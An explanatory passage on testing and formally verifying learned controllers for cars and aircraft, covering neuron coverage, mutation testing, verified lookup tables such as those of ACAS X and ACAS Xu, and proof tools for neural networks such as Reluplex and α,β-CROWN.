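Early results looked promising, and some came from driving networks. DeepXplore starts with an ordinary image and several networks trained for the same task. It changes the image step by step using the networks' gradients, which show how each pixel affects the outputs. The changes aim to make one network disagree with the others and to activate neurons that have not yet been active. Disagreement serves as the test oracle, since at least one network is probably wrong. For one such image, a slightly darkened road scene, Nvidia's steering network DAVE-2 turned right into a guardrail instead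 of left.

Pei and colleagues tested DeepXplore on 15 networks across five datasets, most of which were unrelated to driving. It found a failure about once a second on a laptop, and its images reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random ones. Retraining the networks on DeepXplore's images improved accuracy by up to 3%. However, DeepXplore searches for disagreement between networks and higher coverage together, so its success doesn't show that seeking coverage led it to the faults.

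DeepTest (2018) focused on steering networks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepTest's method as a greedy search that transforms road images to increase neuron coverage. DeepTest used a metamorphic oracle, which compared the steering angle for a changed image with the angle for the original. Harel-Canada and colleagues credit DeepTest with preliminary evidence that neuron coverage rises with the number of defects found.

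*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offered another explanation for such results. Many studies had added adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool the network) to a test set and found that coverage and failures both increased. But a search for images that fool the network will find failures whether or not anyone measures coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link more directly. They modified two standard attack algorithms to also spread activity more evenly across the neurons, which raises coverage. By varying the strength of this effect, they produced 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images. They used eight networks: four that read handwritten digits, two that classify small photographs, and two versions of DAVE-2 with 82,669 neurons each. They then checked whether test sets with higher coverage caused errors more often,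 looked more natural, and produced more evenly spread predictions.

| Outcome, 64 results each | Strongly positive link with coverage | Negative link | Remaining results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 | 33 | 29 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 | 44 | 19 |
| Even spread of predictions | 3 | 21 | 40 |

This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about using it to describe tests that engineers have collected on the road. The modified attacks could change each image only slightly, and they used some of that change to activate more neurons instead of fooling the network, which may explain part of the negative link. The defects were also successful attacks, whereas a driving network is more likely to meet fog or an unusual trailer. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless, and they note that they found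 a lack of correlation, not a causal effect.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared a coverage-guided test generator with a gradient-based attack that ignores coverage. The attack found more errors, and adding inputs that raised coverage to the training data did not reliably make the network more robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the work with more datasets and networks and again found that higher coverage did not improve the networks. However, retraining on images from the attack did not remove the errors that the coverage-guided generator had found, so the two methods seem to expose different weaknesses.

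In their survey, Guo and colleagues counted 19 empirical studies of these methods up to May 2025. The studies' results do not all agree, but the simplest measures do worst. Larger test sets tend to score higher whatever they contain, so a 2024 study compared sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial images. Surprise coverage increased with the share of adversarial images, while the measures based on individual neuron outputs did not. Neuron coverage did increase with the number of object classes in a test set, at least when there were few classes. A 2025 study that used metamorphic testing to detect errors found some links between coverage and errors, but these changed with the size of the test set, the dataset and the relation that each pair of outputs was supposed to satisfy. Most of this research concerns small image classifiers, and its results may not apply to large driving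 networks that combine images from several cameras over time.

Critics sometimes expect too much of neuron coverage when they compare it with code coverage, which, as Harel-Canada and colleagues point out, may not correlate with defect detection either. But when code coverage is low, engineers can at least see which statements are untested and which requirements those statements serve. An inactive neuron usually corresponds to no requirement, so the engineer may not know what kind of test is missing.

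### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures directly whether a set of tests can detect faults. Engineers make many copies of a program, each with one small planted fault, and run the tests on all of them. They call the copies mutants, and a test "kills" a mutant if its result differs from that of the original. The mutation score is

killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants),

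where an equivalent mutant is one whose change has no effect on its behaviour.

For example, changing the plus sign to a minus in the braking formula gives d ≤ v²/16 − 0.2v. At 20 m/s, the mutant brakes at 21 m instead of 29 m. A test at 10 m doesn't kill it because both versions brake, but a test at 28 m does. If the mutant survives every test, the engineer knows that no test falls between the two thresholds. Replacing v with its absolute value creates an equivalent mutant, since the speed is never negative. No general method can identify all equivalent mutants, so a low score may be partly due to them.

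The idea also works on the two-neuron network. Changing the weight of −2 to −2.2 creates a mutant, and a test kills it if the original network meets the requirement on that test but the mutant doesn't. The earlier test at x = 0.6 doesn't kill the mutant, although neuron coverage was 100%. At the upper end of the range, the mutant's output drops below 0.2 only when x is above 0.75. An engineer who looks there for a test that kills the mutant will probably discover the real fault, because the original network also fails on four fifths of the inputs between 0.75 and 1.

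For large networks, researchers create mutants by changing weights, removing neurons or corrupting the training data. If they retrain the network, they have to allow for chance, because two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different networks. According to Guo and colleagues, a 2020 comparison by Jahangirova and others found that mutation scores responded more clearly to errors than neuron coverage or surprise did.

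Kim, Humbatova and colleagues used 101 mutants, versions of an image classifier with planted faults, to question an assumption behind NLC. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer make a poor test set. The ordinary test set detected 44 mutants, and a version with such changes detected 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better. Neither set detected even half of the mutants, which matters more for safety, though some of the undetected mutants may have been equivalent to the original classifier.

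Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposes planting faults in the messages between a vehicle's modules instead of in the network. Many accidents arise from how the modules interact, and a perception error matters only if the rest of the system fails to cope with it. The method has four main steps:

1. Engineers use a hazard analysis to list dangerous failures, such as planning software that receives no data about the vehicle ahead.
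2. They turn each one into a temporary fault, for example by deleting an obstacle from the perception messages between the second and third seconds of a simulation.
3. They run every test scenario with and without the fault. A mutant is "weakly killed" if the steering, throttle or brake commands change, and "strongly killed" if the vehicle also breaks a safety rule that it otherwise keeps.
4. If a mutant is weakly but never strongly killed, they search for a scenario in which the fault becomes dangerous and add it to the test set.

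How much a fault matters depends on when it happens. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its braking controller fails to detect an obstacle for one second. If this happens 100 m away, the obstacle is detected again at 80 m and the outcome is the same. If it happens at 29 m, just as the car should brake, the obstacle is detected again at 9 m and the car hits it at about 18 m/s. A test set without the second kind of scenario cannot show whether the vehicle has any protection against a brief perception failure.

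Shin's paper sets out a plan and contains no experiment. It treats any mutant that is never weakly killed as equivalent, but a poor set of scenarios would also fail to weakly kill some mutants, and would then look more complete than it is. Mutation testing also relies on the coupling effect, the observation that tests that detect simple faults usually detect complicated ones too. Shin notes that this still needs confirming for driving systems, and that a simulator may give different results for identical runs. The method also needs messages between separate parts, which is a problem for end-to-end networks. Designs like UniAD might provide them, but DAVE-2 has no such messages between the camera image and the steering command.

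Even a perfect score would show only that the scenarios could reveal the danger if perception lost an obstacle at a critical moment, not how often the real network loses one.

### Coverage and failure rates

No study appears to have linked a level of neuron coverage to a failure rate. The two-neuron network shows why this would be difficult. If its weight of −2 becomes −1, the output stays at 0.5 for every x above 0.5, and the network fails on 20% of the input range instead of 40%. Both versions pass the test at x = 0.6 with 100% coverage. Like scenario coverage, neuron coverage also does not account for how often each input occurs on the road. Wiesbrock accepts that measures based on a network's structure can point to systematic errors, but says they do not prove that the network works well enough in use.

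The measures can still help engineers find new tests. If a new batch of recordings activates neurons that no earlier test did, or activates them outside their usual range, engineers should probably review those recordings first. Surprise measures are more promising for this than plain neuron coverage, although the studies in Guo and colleagues' survey disagree about whether they work better than choosing the images on which the network is least certain. The vehicle can also use the same records of normal activity to lower confidence in an output when neuron activity is unlike anything in training.

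In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl recommend combining measures of a network's internal activity with measures that do not depend on its structure, such as coverage of driving situations. This is useful when engineers retrain a network often, because a list of driving situations remains valid after each update. They have to measure neuron activity again each time, and a neuron may no longer respond to the same things.

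## Can the learning be done beforehand and stored in a table that can be checked?

Engineers can judge the entries of a lookup table much more easily than a neuron's activity, because nobody has specified what the neuron should do. A lookup table is a stored grid of input values with an output for each, such as "at 40 m and 24 m/s, brake fully", and the controller interpolates between grid points. If engineers can move everything a controller has learned into such a table, a computer can check the whole controller against a requirement instead of testing a sample of its behaviour.

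### Learn, store, check, freeze

The method depends on offline learning, which ends before deployment. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on recorded data, or have a program optimise the controller against a model of the vehicle and its surroundings.
2. Run the result at every grid point and write the outputs into a table.
3. Check every cell, meaning the region between neighbouring grid points, and correct the cells that fail.
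4. Freeze the table and install the same copy in every vehicle.

The network has no further role after step 2, so it doesn't matter that nobody can read its weights.

A controller that learns online keeps changing, so the car is soon running a different version from the one engineers checked. Suppose a braking controller shortens its braking distance by 1% after every stop that proves unnecessary. At 20 m/s, it correctly starts braking 29 m from an obstacle. After 20 unnecessary stops, it starts braking at 23.7 m and hits a real obstacle at about 9 m/s. Each car in the fleet also ends up with a different controller, depending on where it has driven.

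Engineers can still improve a frozen table by retraining offline and repeating the check before each release. A small table could also adapt on the road if the vehicle checked each change before using it. Changing one entry of a two-input table affects at most four cells, so this check would be fast.

### Checking the braking table

The braking network from the first section brakes too late above 20 m/s. Tests on held-back data did not reveal this error. Suppose engineers copy the network's decisions into a table with steps of 1 m and 1 m/s, writing 1 for full braking and 0 for none. The table has 3,131 entries, which enclose 3,000 cells.

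Within each cell, the worst corner combines the smallest gap with the highest speed. If the braking formula doesn't require full braking there, it doesn't require it anywhere in the cell. If it does, the check demands a 1 at all four corners. Bilinear interpolation then guarantees full braking throughout the cell. Let s and t be the fractions of the way across the cell in gap and speed. The output is

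(1 − s)(1 − t)B₀₀ + s(1 − t)B₁₀ + (1 − s)tB₀₁ + stB₁₁,

where the B's are the four corner entries. The four weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so four corners of 1 give exactly 1 at every point between them.

Correct entries alone would not be enough, because interpolating between them can give the wrong output. In the cell from 40 to 41 m and 23 to 24 m/s, the formula requires braking at only one corner, 40 m and 24 m/s. A table with 1 at that corner and 0 at the other three matches the formula at all four. But at 40.5 m and 23.95 m/s, the formula requires full braking, an output of 1, and the interpolated output is only 0.475.

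The check requires full braking in 700 of the 3,000 cells. The table copied from the network fails in 109 of them. A table filled in from the exact formula would fail in 92, for the reason just described. The other 17 failures come from the network's mistake at high speed. Engineers can correct all 109 by setting the value at every corner of the 700 cells to 1. A computer can then confirm the result for every combination of gap and speed in the range, including those between grid points.

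This guarantee makes the car brake a little early. At 29 m/s, the car brakes fully from 63 m with the corrected table, although the formula requires it only from 58.4 m. Halving both steps in the table would roughly halve this error but require about four times as many entries. Engineers can check for needless braking similarly, by confirming that the entries are 0 at all four corners of any cell where the gap is comfortably large.

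### What the check leaves out

The proof compares the table with the formula, and the formula may be wrong. A car whose table passes every check will still brake too late on the wet road from the first section. The proof also leaves out sensor errors, although engineers can include an error if they know its maximum size. If the sensor may report a gap up to 2 m too long, they test each cell as though the true gap were 2 m shorter. This method does not work for a sensor that misses the obstacle completely.

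The table's range also matters because many tables treat an input beyond the last grid point as if it were at that point. A car travelling at 33 m/s needs 74.7 m to stop, but a table that ends at 30 m/s would apply full braking only from 63 m.

The table must also be the last step before the brakes. If other software adjusts the table's output, for example to make braking more comfortable, engineers have to check the table and that software together. The designers of the best-known system of this kind, which comes from aviation, added such adjustments.

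### Aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X, the successor to an onboard system called TCAS, to prevent mid-air collisions. The version for airliners advises the pilot to change or keep the aircraft's vertical speed, for instance to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes how it chooses an advisory. A table holds a score for each possible action in each state of an encounter. ACAS X interpolates between the table's grid points, applies some additional rules, and normally issues the advisory with the highest score.

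The table comes from dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter. Its designers give a near mid-air collision a large negative score and an advisory a small negative one, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often. A near collision here means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For every earlier state s and action a, the program calculates

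Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the immediate score, P is the probability that the next state is s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. This method optimises against a probability model rather than learning from recordings, but it also produces numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

The scores balance the risk of a near collision against the penalty for issuing an advisory. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 100 for an advisory. If an advisory lowers the risk from 3% to 1%, the expected penalty is 200 points with the advisory and 300 without it, so ACAS X issues the advisory. If it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.5%, the expected penalty is 150 points with the advisory and 100 without it, so ACAS X stays silent even though an advisory would be safer.

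Checking the table cell by cell was impractical. It has 29,212,664 interpolation regions in five dimensions, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) reports that this leads to at least half a trillion cases. Each case also involves the continuous movement of two aircraft after the advisory, which is much harder to analyse than one comparison with a braking formula.

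For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out the region of positions and speeds in which following it prevents every near collision. They proved these "safe regions" correct with KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They then compared the regions with the advisories that ACAS X gives.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model allows the pilot 5 seconds to react and then assumes a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. If the aircraft stays level during the delay, it has gained 100 feet after about 10.6 seconds. An intruder at the same height, closing at 1,000 feet per second, must therefore be at least 11,000 feet (3.4 km) away when the advice comes. If the table gives this advice at a shorter distance, a pilot could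 follow it and still have a near collision.

Jeannin and colleagues found cases where the advisory from the version of ACAS X then under development conflicted with their theorem. Some conflicts may reflect the deliberate trade-off between safety and avoiding unnecessary alerts, and an advisory that is unsafe by itself may be acceptable if a later one can correct it. They therefore extended the safe regions to allow for later corrections, and this analysis also revealed unexpected behaviour. The formulas represent speeds, delays and accelerations as symbols, so engineers can reuse them for later versions of the table.

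The theorem relies on a model in which both aircraft fly straight when viewed from above, the intruder's vertical speed stays constant, and the pilot complies in time. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions weaken the guarantee. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* relaxes one of them by letting the intruder act independently, including in ways that interfere with the escape. An equivalent theorem for cars would have to cover drivers and pedestrians who change direction within a second.

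The original proof also took hundreds of hours of human effort, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to derive formulas for the safe regions automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses ACAS X to show how engineers can carry a safety proof over to a rewritten version of a model instead of starting again. Such methods matter because companies rarely design industrial systems with verification in mind, as *Formal verification of ACAS X, an industrial airborne collision avoidance system* notes.

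### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise left and right turns. Its table for horizontal manoeuvres has seven inputs: the distance and direction of the intruder, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Removing grid points where the scores changed smoothly left 120 million points with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. This was still too large for older certified aircraft computers, for which they considered anything below 120 MB small enough.

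They trained a neural network to be a compressed copy of the table. A small error in a score is harmless unless it changes which action scores highest, so the training penalised errors more heavily if they lowered the best action's score or raised another's. With ordinary training, the network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories, depending on the advisory. The adjusted penalty raised this to 90–94%.

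The final single network occupied 2.4 MB and chose a different action from the table at 2.02% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million states. Any check of the table no longer applies in those states. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network still had fewer near collisions than the table, 1.27 per 10,000 compared with 1.55. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network varying smoothly, whereas the ACAS Xu table uses the nearest grid point and changes in steps.

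The single network took 50 times as long to compute an advisory, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones, each covering part of the table. The first set had more near collisions than the table. One reason for the networks' remaining problems was that their training had ignored the adjustments ACAS Xu makes to the scores after reading them from the table, for example to avoid ending a strong turn too early. After this was corrected, the networks had 1.451 near collisions per 10,000 encounters and the table had 1.472. Over 10 million encounters, the difference is about 21 in nearly 1,500 and could easily be chance. The networks also reversed the direction of their advice more often than the table.

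Researchers have since used these networks to develop proof methods such as Reluplex, which is explained in the next section. More recent work suggests the networks may be unnecessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compresses the horizontal tables without changing any advisory.

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a table as a series of yes-or-no tests on the binary digits of the inputs and stores repeated parts only once. For the braking table, the first test could be whether the gap is 64 m or more. If it is, the answer is "don't brake" at every speed, so one branch replaces 1,147 of the 3,131 entries. ACAS Xu has one table for each of the five possible previous advisories. Each table takes 944 MB, and the corresponding diagrams take between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. Boniol and colleagues generated program code from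 the diagrams and confirmed that it gave the right answer for every entry.

The diagrams also let a computer check a requirement over the whole table at once. The computer finds the set of states that meet the requirement's conditions but receive a forbidden advisory. If the set is empty, the requirement holds. Otherwise, each member is a counterexample. Boniol and colleagues checked ten requirements that researchers had written for the neural networks. Four failed on at least one of the tables, and the counterexamples were actual entries in the reference tables. The requirements, the tables or both may need correcting, and a proof cannot show which.

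They also found that the neural networks agreed with the tables in only 57–70% of the states that require a turn. This looks much worse than what Julian and colleagues reported, but the two teams probably used different tables. The older table had 120 million grid points in total, while each of the five newer ones has about 90 million. The low agreement may be partly because ACAS Xu changed after the networks were trained.

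The exact method is also limited, because a diagram stores only the chosen advisory and not the scores. ACAS Xu needs those scores to compare several intruders, so the 2026 version handles only one intruder at a time.

### Tables with a known shape, and decision trees

Engineers can also restrict the learning so that every possible result has a desired property. Maya Gupta and colleagues at Google did this in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2016). Their method learns the table entries from data but ensures that the output never falls, or never rises, as a chosen input increases. It requires each entry to be at least as large as its neighbour in the relevant direction, and interpolation preserves the property between grid points. They applied the method to problems with up to 16 inputs, none of which involved driving.

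For the braking table, the natural rule is that a shorter gap or a higher speed must never lead to weaker braking. Checking this takes 6,130 comparisons between neighbouring entries. Engineers then need to look at only one entry for each of the 31 speeds, because if the table brakes fully at 63 m and 29 m/s, for example, it must also brake fully at every shorter gap at that speed. A table that follows the rule is also "rational" in the sense that Li and colleagues used for autopilots, because handling a hard case correctly guarantees that it handles the easier ones correctly. But the table may still be wrong. The braking network's faulty threshold would have satisfied the rule, because it increased steadily with speed.

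A decision tree stores a controller as a sequence of comparisons, such as "is the gap below 30 m?" followed by "is the speed above 18 m/s?". All situations that follow the same path through the tree receive the same action, so a tree can use a few large regions where a table needs thousands of equal cells. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presented VIPER, a method that trains a tree to imitate a neural network.

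VIPER first records what the network does and fits a tree to those decisions. The tree then controls the system while VIPER records what the network would have done in the situations that arise and adds those decisions to the training data. The added data matter because a slightly inaccurate tree soon reaches situations that the network would have avoided. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would have serious consequences. Bastani and colleagues proved that one of their trees never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart.

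These were small tasks with only a few numerical inputs. Larger tasks need larger trees. Julian and colleagues found that even trees of up to 100 MB fitted the ACAS Xu table poorly, choosing the wrong action in more than 6% of states, about three times the error rate of their 2.4 MB network.

### Tables that are correct from the start

Another approach builds the table from the requirement, so its decisions need no separate check. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023) demonstrates this on simple models of cars that must reach a target area without touching an obstacle. A program divides all possible positions, angles and speeds into cells. For each cell and each command, it determines every cell the car could be in a moment later. It then works backwards from the target, repeatedly adding any cell that touches no obstacle and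 from which some command leads only to cells already added. The result is a table of commands that will bring the car to the target from every cell included.

The tables quickly become very large. In the model with five variables (two for position and one each for angle, speed and turning rate), the controller took up about 47 GB. Majumdar and colleagues trained a network on the entire table and compared the two in every cell. The network chose an unsuitable command in 0.45% of the cells, and a small additional table stores the right commands for those cells. The network takes up 1.5 MB, and together the network and the small table keep the guarantee of the original table because the comparison covered every cell.

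van der Velden (2020), in *Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers*, approaches the same storage problem by alternating between training a network and verifying it. In both cases the guarantee is only as good as the model of the vehicle. The five-variable car has no tyres that can slip and no other traffic. Majumdar and colleagues also derived the possible movements in their experiments from sampled trajectories, so those guarantees hold with a stated confidence rather than with certainty.

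### Lookup tables in cars

Lookup tables are already common in vehicle software. Some model components that have no convenient equation, and others act as control rules. In *Fast Automatic Verification of Large-Scale Systems with Lookup Tables*, Arichega, Dathathri and colleagues point out that tables are hard to verify mainly when one table's output is another's input, because the number of combinations multiplies at every step. They estimate that one small component of a production system could have more than 10⁵⁰ cases.

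The example is an adaptive cruise control with three tables. The first chooses a following distance from the car's speed, and the second chooses an acceleration. The third is a monitor that predicts what the gap will be a moment later. The tables have 21, 1,155 and 385 grid points, which give 9,338,175 combinations. The monitor was required never to predict a negative gap, which would mean a collision. A commercial verification tool could not handle the problem, and a general-purpose solver had not finished after 48 hours.

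Osiris, a tool by Arichega and colleagues, approximates each table with a simpler function f(x) and finds a margin ε such that every table value, including the interpolated ones, lies between f(x) − ε and f(x) + ε. If the requirement holds for all values within these bands, it holds for the tables. If it fails, the tool checks the original entries near the failure to determine whether the failure also occurs in the tables.

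Osiris found a real violation in three and a half minutes. The cars were 3 cm apart and closing at 4 m/s, and the controller braked at only 2 m/s², so the monitor predicted an overlap of just under 1 cm. No controller could have prevented this collision, so the requirement needed a minimum starting gap. The researchers instead relaxed it to allow a predicted overlap of up to 1.76 m, which is a very weak safety property, and the tool proved this version in 20 minutes. The bands were also wide, with a margin of almost 30 m either way for the following distance.

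The paper gives the monitor's prediction time as 0.1 s, but the predicted gap in the counterexample matches a prediction time of 0.01 s. The mismatch may be a misprint or an error in the monitor's table. If the table is wrong, the proof would still be valid, because it covers the tables as they are, not as their designers intended them. The proof also doesn't follow the two cars over time, as a proof of the closed loop would have to.

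### How large a table can get

Tables grow as quickly as the grid of braking tests did. With 20 levels for each input, a table for ten inputs needs 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, entries. A lane change can easily involve ten inputs: the car's own speed and position in the lane, the distances and speeds of three other vehicles, the slope, and the road condition. At one byte per entry, the table would occupy about 10 TB. A computer that checked a million entries a second would need about 119 days, which is inconvenient but possible. With twelve inputs, it would need about 130 years.

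Using only twenty levels would also divide gaps of 0 to 100 m into steps of more than 5 m, and the rule for the worst corner would then make the car brake much too early in many situations. Compression reduces storage, but the methods described above first need the complete table, or something equivalent, to train on or convert.

ACAS Xu avoids some of this growth by scoring each intruder separately and then combining the scores, for instance by considering only the most dangerous intruder. A car could do the same with other road users. But checking the separate scores would not prove that the combined decision is safe, because braking for the car ahead may be wrong when a lorry is close behind.

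A table cannot cover every possible camera image. Even a 10-by-10 image with only black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or more than 10³⁰. A lookup table can therefore replace a learned component only after perception has reduced the scene to a few quantities, such as gap and speed. Tables suit low-level control and some decisions in a modular pipeline. An end-to-end network that converts camera images into a steering angle has no stage that a table of manageable size could replace, unless its designers build one in.

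### Checkable but not legible

People can look up any of 120 million table entries without understanding the rule behind them. The ACAS Xu diagrams reproduce the tables exactly and are much smaller, but as program code they still take about 1.5 million lines. The four failed requirements also suggest that specialists expected the system to behave in ways it does not, although they originally wrote those requirements for the networks.

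A good representation can make some of the table's structure visible. When software rearranged the ACAS Xu diagrams to save space, it moved the questions about vertical timing to the end. Boniol and colleagues take this as a sign that timing has little influence on the advice compared with the other inputs. Julian and colleagues mapped the advisories for selected encounters, so an engineer can see where the system advises turning left or right. But each map varies only two of the seven inputs and holds the others constant.

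Tables help more with diagnosis. A failed check identifies the exact state and entry, and in the braking table an engineer can correct that entry and recheck the four cells around it. In a table from dynamic programming, correcting the entry doesn't fix the cause of the error, which may lie in the scores for alerts and near collisions or in the model of how aircraft move. If engineers change the scores or the model, they have to recompute the table, which may change millions of entries, and run the whole check again.

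## Can a neural-network controller be proved safe?

Engineers can copy only some networks into a table and check every cell. If the network itself goes into the vehicle, they need a proof about the network. They might prove an output bound, which covers only the network and means that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. Or they might prove closed-loop safety, which means that the network and vehicle together never reach a dangerous state from any of the stated starting situations.

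A network can satisfy a proven bound on its output and still cause a crash. Suppose engineers prove that a braking network always brakes fully when the gap to an obstacle is below 30 m and the speed is above 20 m/s. At 25 m/s, the car in the earlier example needs 44 m to stop, so if the network does not brake until the gap is 30 m, it satisfies the bound but the car hits the obstacle at 15 m/s.

### Bounding the output of two neurons

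The two-neuron network from the discussion of coverage computes y = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1. Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

- relu(x) lies between 0 and 1.
- x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so relu(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
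- y is therefore at least 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1 and at most 1 − 2 × 0 = 1.

The bound y ≤ 1 is correct but too weak, because it combines the first neuron's highest value with the second neuron's lowest, and no single input produces both. The first neuron is highest at x = 1, and the second is lowest only when x is 0.5 or less.

Case splitting removes this error. If x is at most 0.5, the second neuron is off and y = x, which is at most 0.5. If x is above 0.5, both neurons are on and y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which is below 0.5. This proves that y ≤ 0.5 for every input, as required. The second case also shows that y falls below the required minimum of 0.2 when x exceeds 0.8, the fault that a test with 100% neuron coverage missed.

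Every neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases. Verification programs avoid checking most of them individually. Many neurons stay on, or stay off, for the whole input set, so the program doesn't have to consider both possibilities. It can also drop a case as soon as a rough bound shows that the case meets the requirement.

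Better bounds reduce the splitting further. Bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input, using straight lines in place of fixed intervals. For any α between 0 and 1, relu(z) is at least αz, so the small network satisfies

y ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5).

With α = 0 or α = 1, this gives only y ≤ 1. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound becomes y ≤ 0.5, the exact maximum, without any splitting. The program α,β-CROWN adjusts such values automatically to tighten the bounds, and splits neurons where the bounds are still too loose. It came first in the latest annual competition for these tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

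### From Reluplex to current tools

Guy Katz and colleagues published an early tool, Reluplex, in 2017 and tried it on the ACAS Xu networks, the compressed copies of a collision-avoidance table. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets neurons' values temporarily violate the on-or-off rule, then corrects them one neuron at a time. It considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only if the corrections keep failing.

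Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. One of their ten requirements is that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching. Ladner and colleagues report that the original checks took from seconds to days and some never finished. The 2026 competition included 186 checks of these networks and allowed 116 seconds for each.

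Eleven teams entered that competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from the year before, when eight teams entered. The organisers allow up to six hours for each set of problems. The table describes some of the problems the tools attempted in 2026, but does not show which ones they solved.

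| Task | Network | Inputs that one proof must cover | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons | A region of the five inputs | 116 s |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, almost all binary | One photo, with every pixel value changed by at most 1 to 15 | 480 s |
| Recognition of small photos (CIFAR-100) | Up to 19 convolutional and 2 linear layers | Small changes to one photo | 100 s |
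| Recognition of large photos (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | One photo, with between one and all 150,528 pixel values changed | Six hours for the whole set |

The third column matters more than the second. A proof about a network with 138 million parameters still covers only slight variations of one photograph. Another set of problems deals with camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

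Often, even these local proofs can't be obtained. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods that make networks easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One network labelled 83.5% of the images correctly. For 66.0%, the program also proved that no change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value would alter the answer, and for 6.6% it ran out of time. A second network, trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the program found a proof for 35.5%. Training a network to be provable evidently makes it much less accurate.

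Requirements that cover all possible inputs are much harder to prove. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) note in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that tools for local proofs sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of neurons. The largest network the researchers themselves had checked over its full input range had 270 neurons. A network that size is large enough for a controller that receives a few distances and speeds, but far too small to process camera images.

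### Following the vehicle through time

Bounds on a network's outputs are not enough to prove a controller safe. Teuber and colleagues point out that several teams had "verified" properties of the ACAS networks, and other researchers then found flight paths on which the networks' advice still leads to a near mid-air collision. The earlier proofs did not include how the aircraft move.

Reachability analysis includes it by calculating where the vehicle could possibly be:

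1. Start with the set of all initial states, for example every gap from 97 to 97.5 m and every speed from 25.2 to 25.5 m/s.
2. Calculate every output the network could give for a state in this set.
3. Calculate every state the vehicle could be in one time step later.
4. Check that none of these states is dangerous, and repeat from step 2 with the new set.

The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so programs enclose them in simpler shapes. These enclosures are larger than the true sets, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose a car is up to 1 m to the left or right of the lane centre, and at each step the controller moves it halfway back to the centre. After one step, the car is at most 0.5 m off. But a program that stores the position and the correction as two separate ranges, ±1 m and ±0.5 m, must allow for a car 1 m to the right moving another 0.5 m right, so it calculates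 a range of ±1.5 m. After ten steps, the true limit is 1 mm and the calculated limit is 58 m. The calculated range still includes every real position, but it is too wide to prove the car safe.

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, prevent this by writing the position and the correction in terms of the same variable. If the position is α, the correction is −0.5α and the next position is 0.5α, so the link between them survives. Their general version, the star set, consists of all points

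x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ,

where c is a centre, the v's are directions, and the α's satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A neuron that could be on or off cuts a star into two smaller stars. The exact method keeps all the pieces. A faster version replaces them after each time step with the smallest box that contains them.

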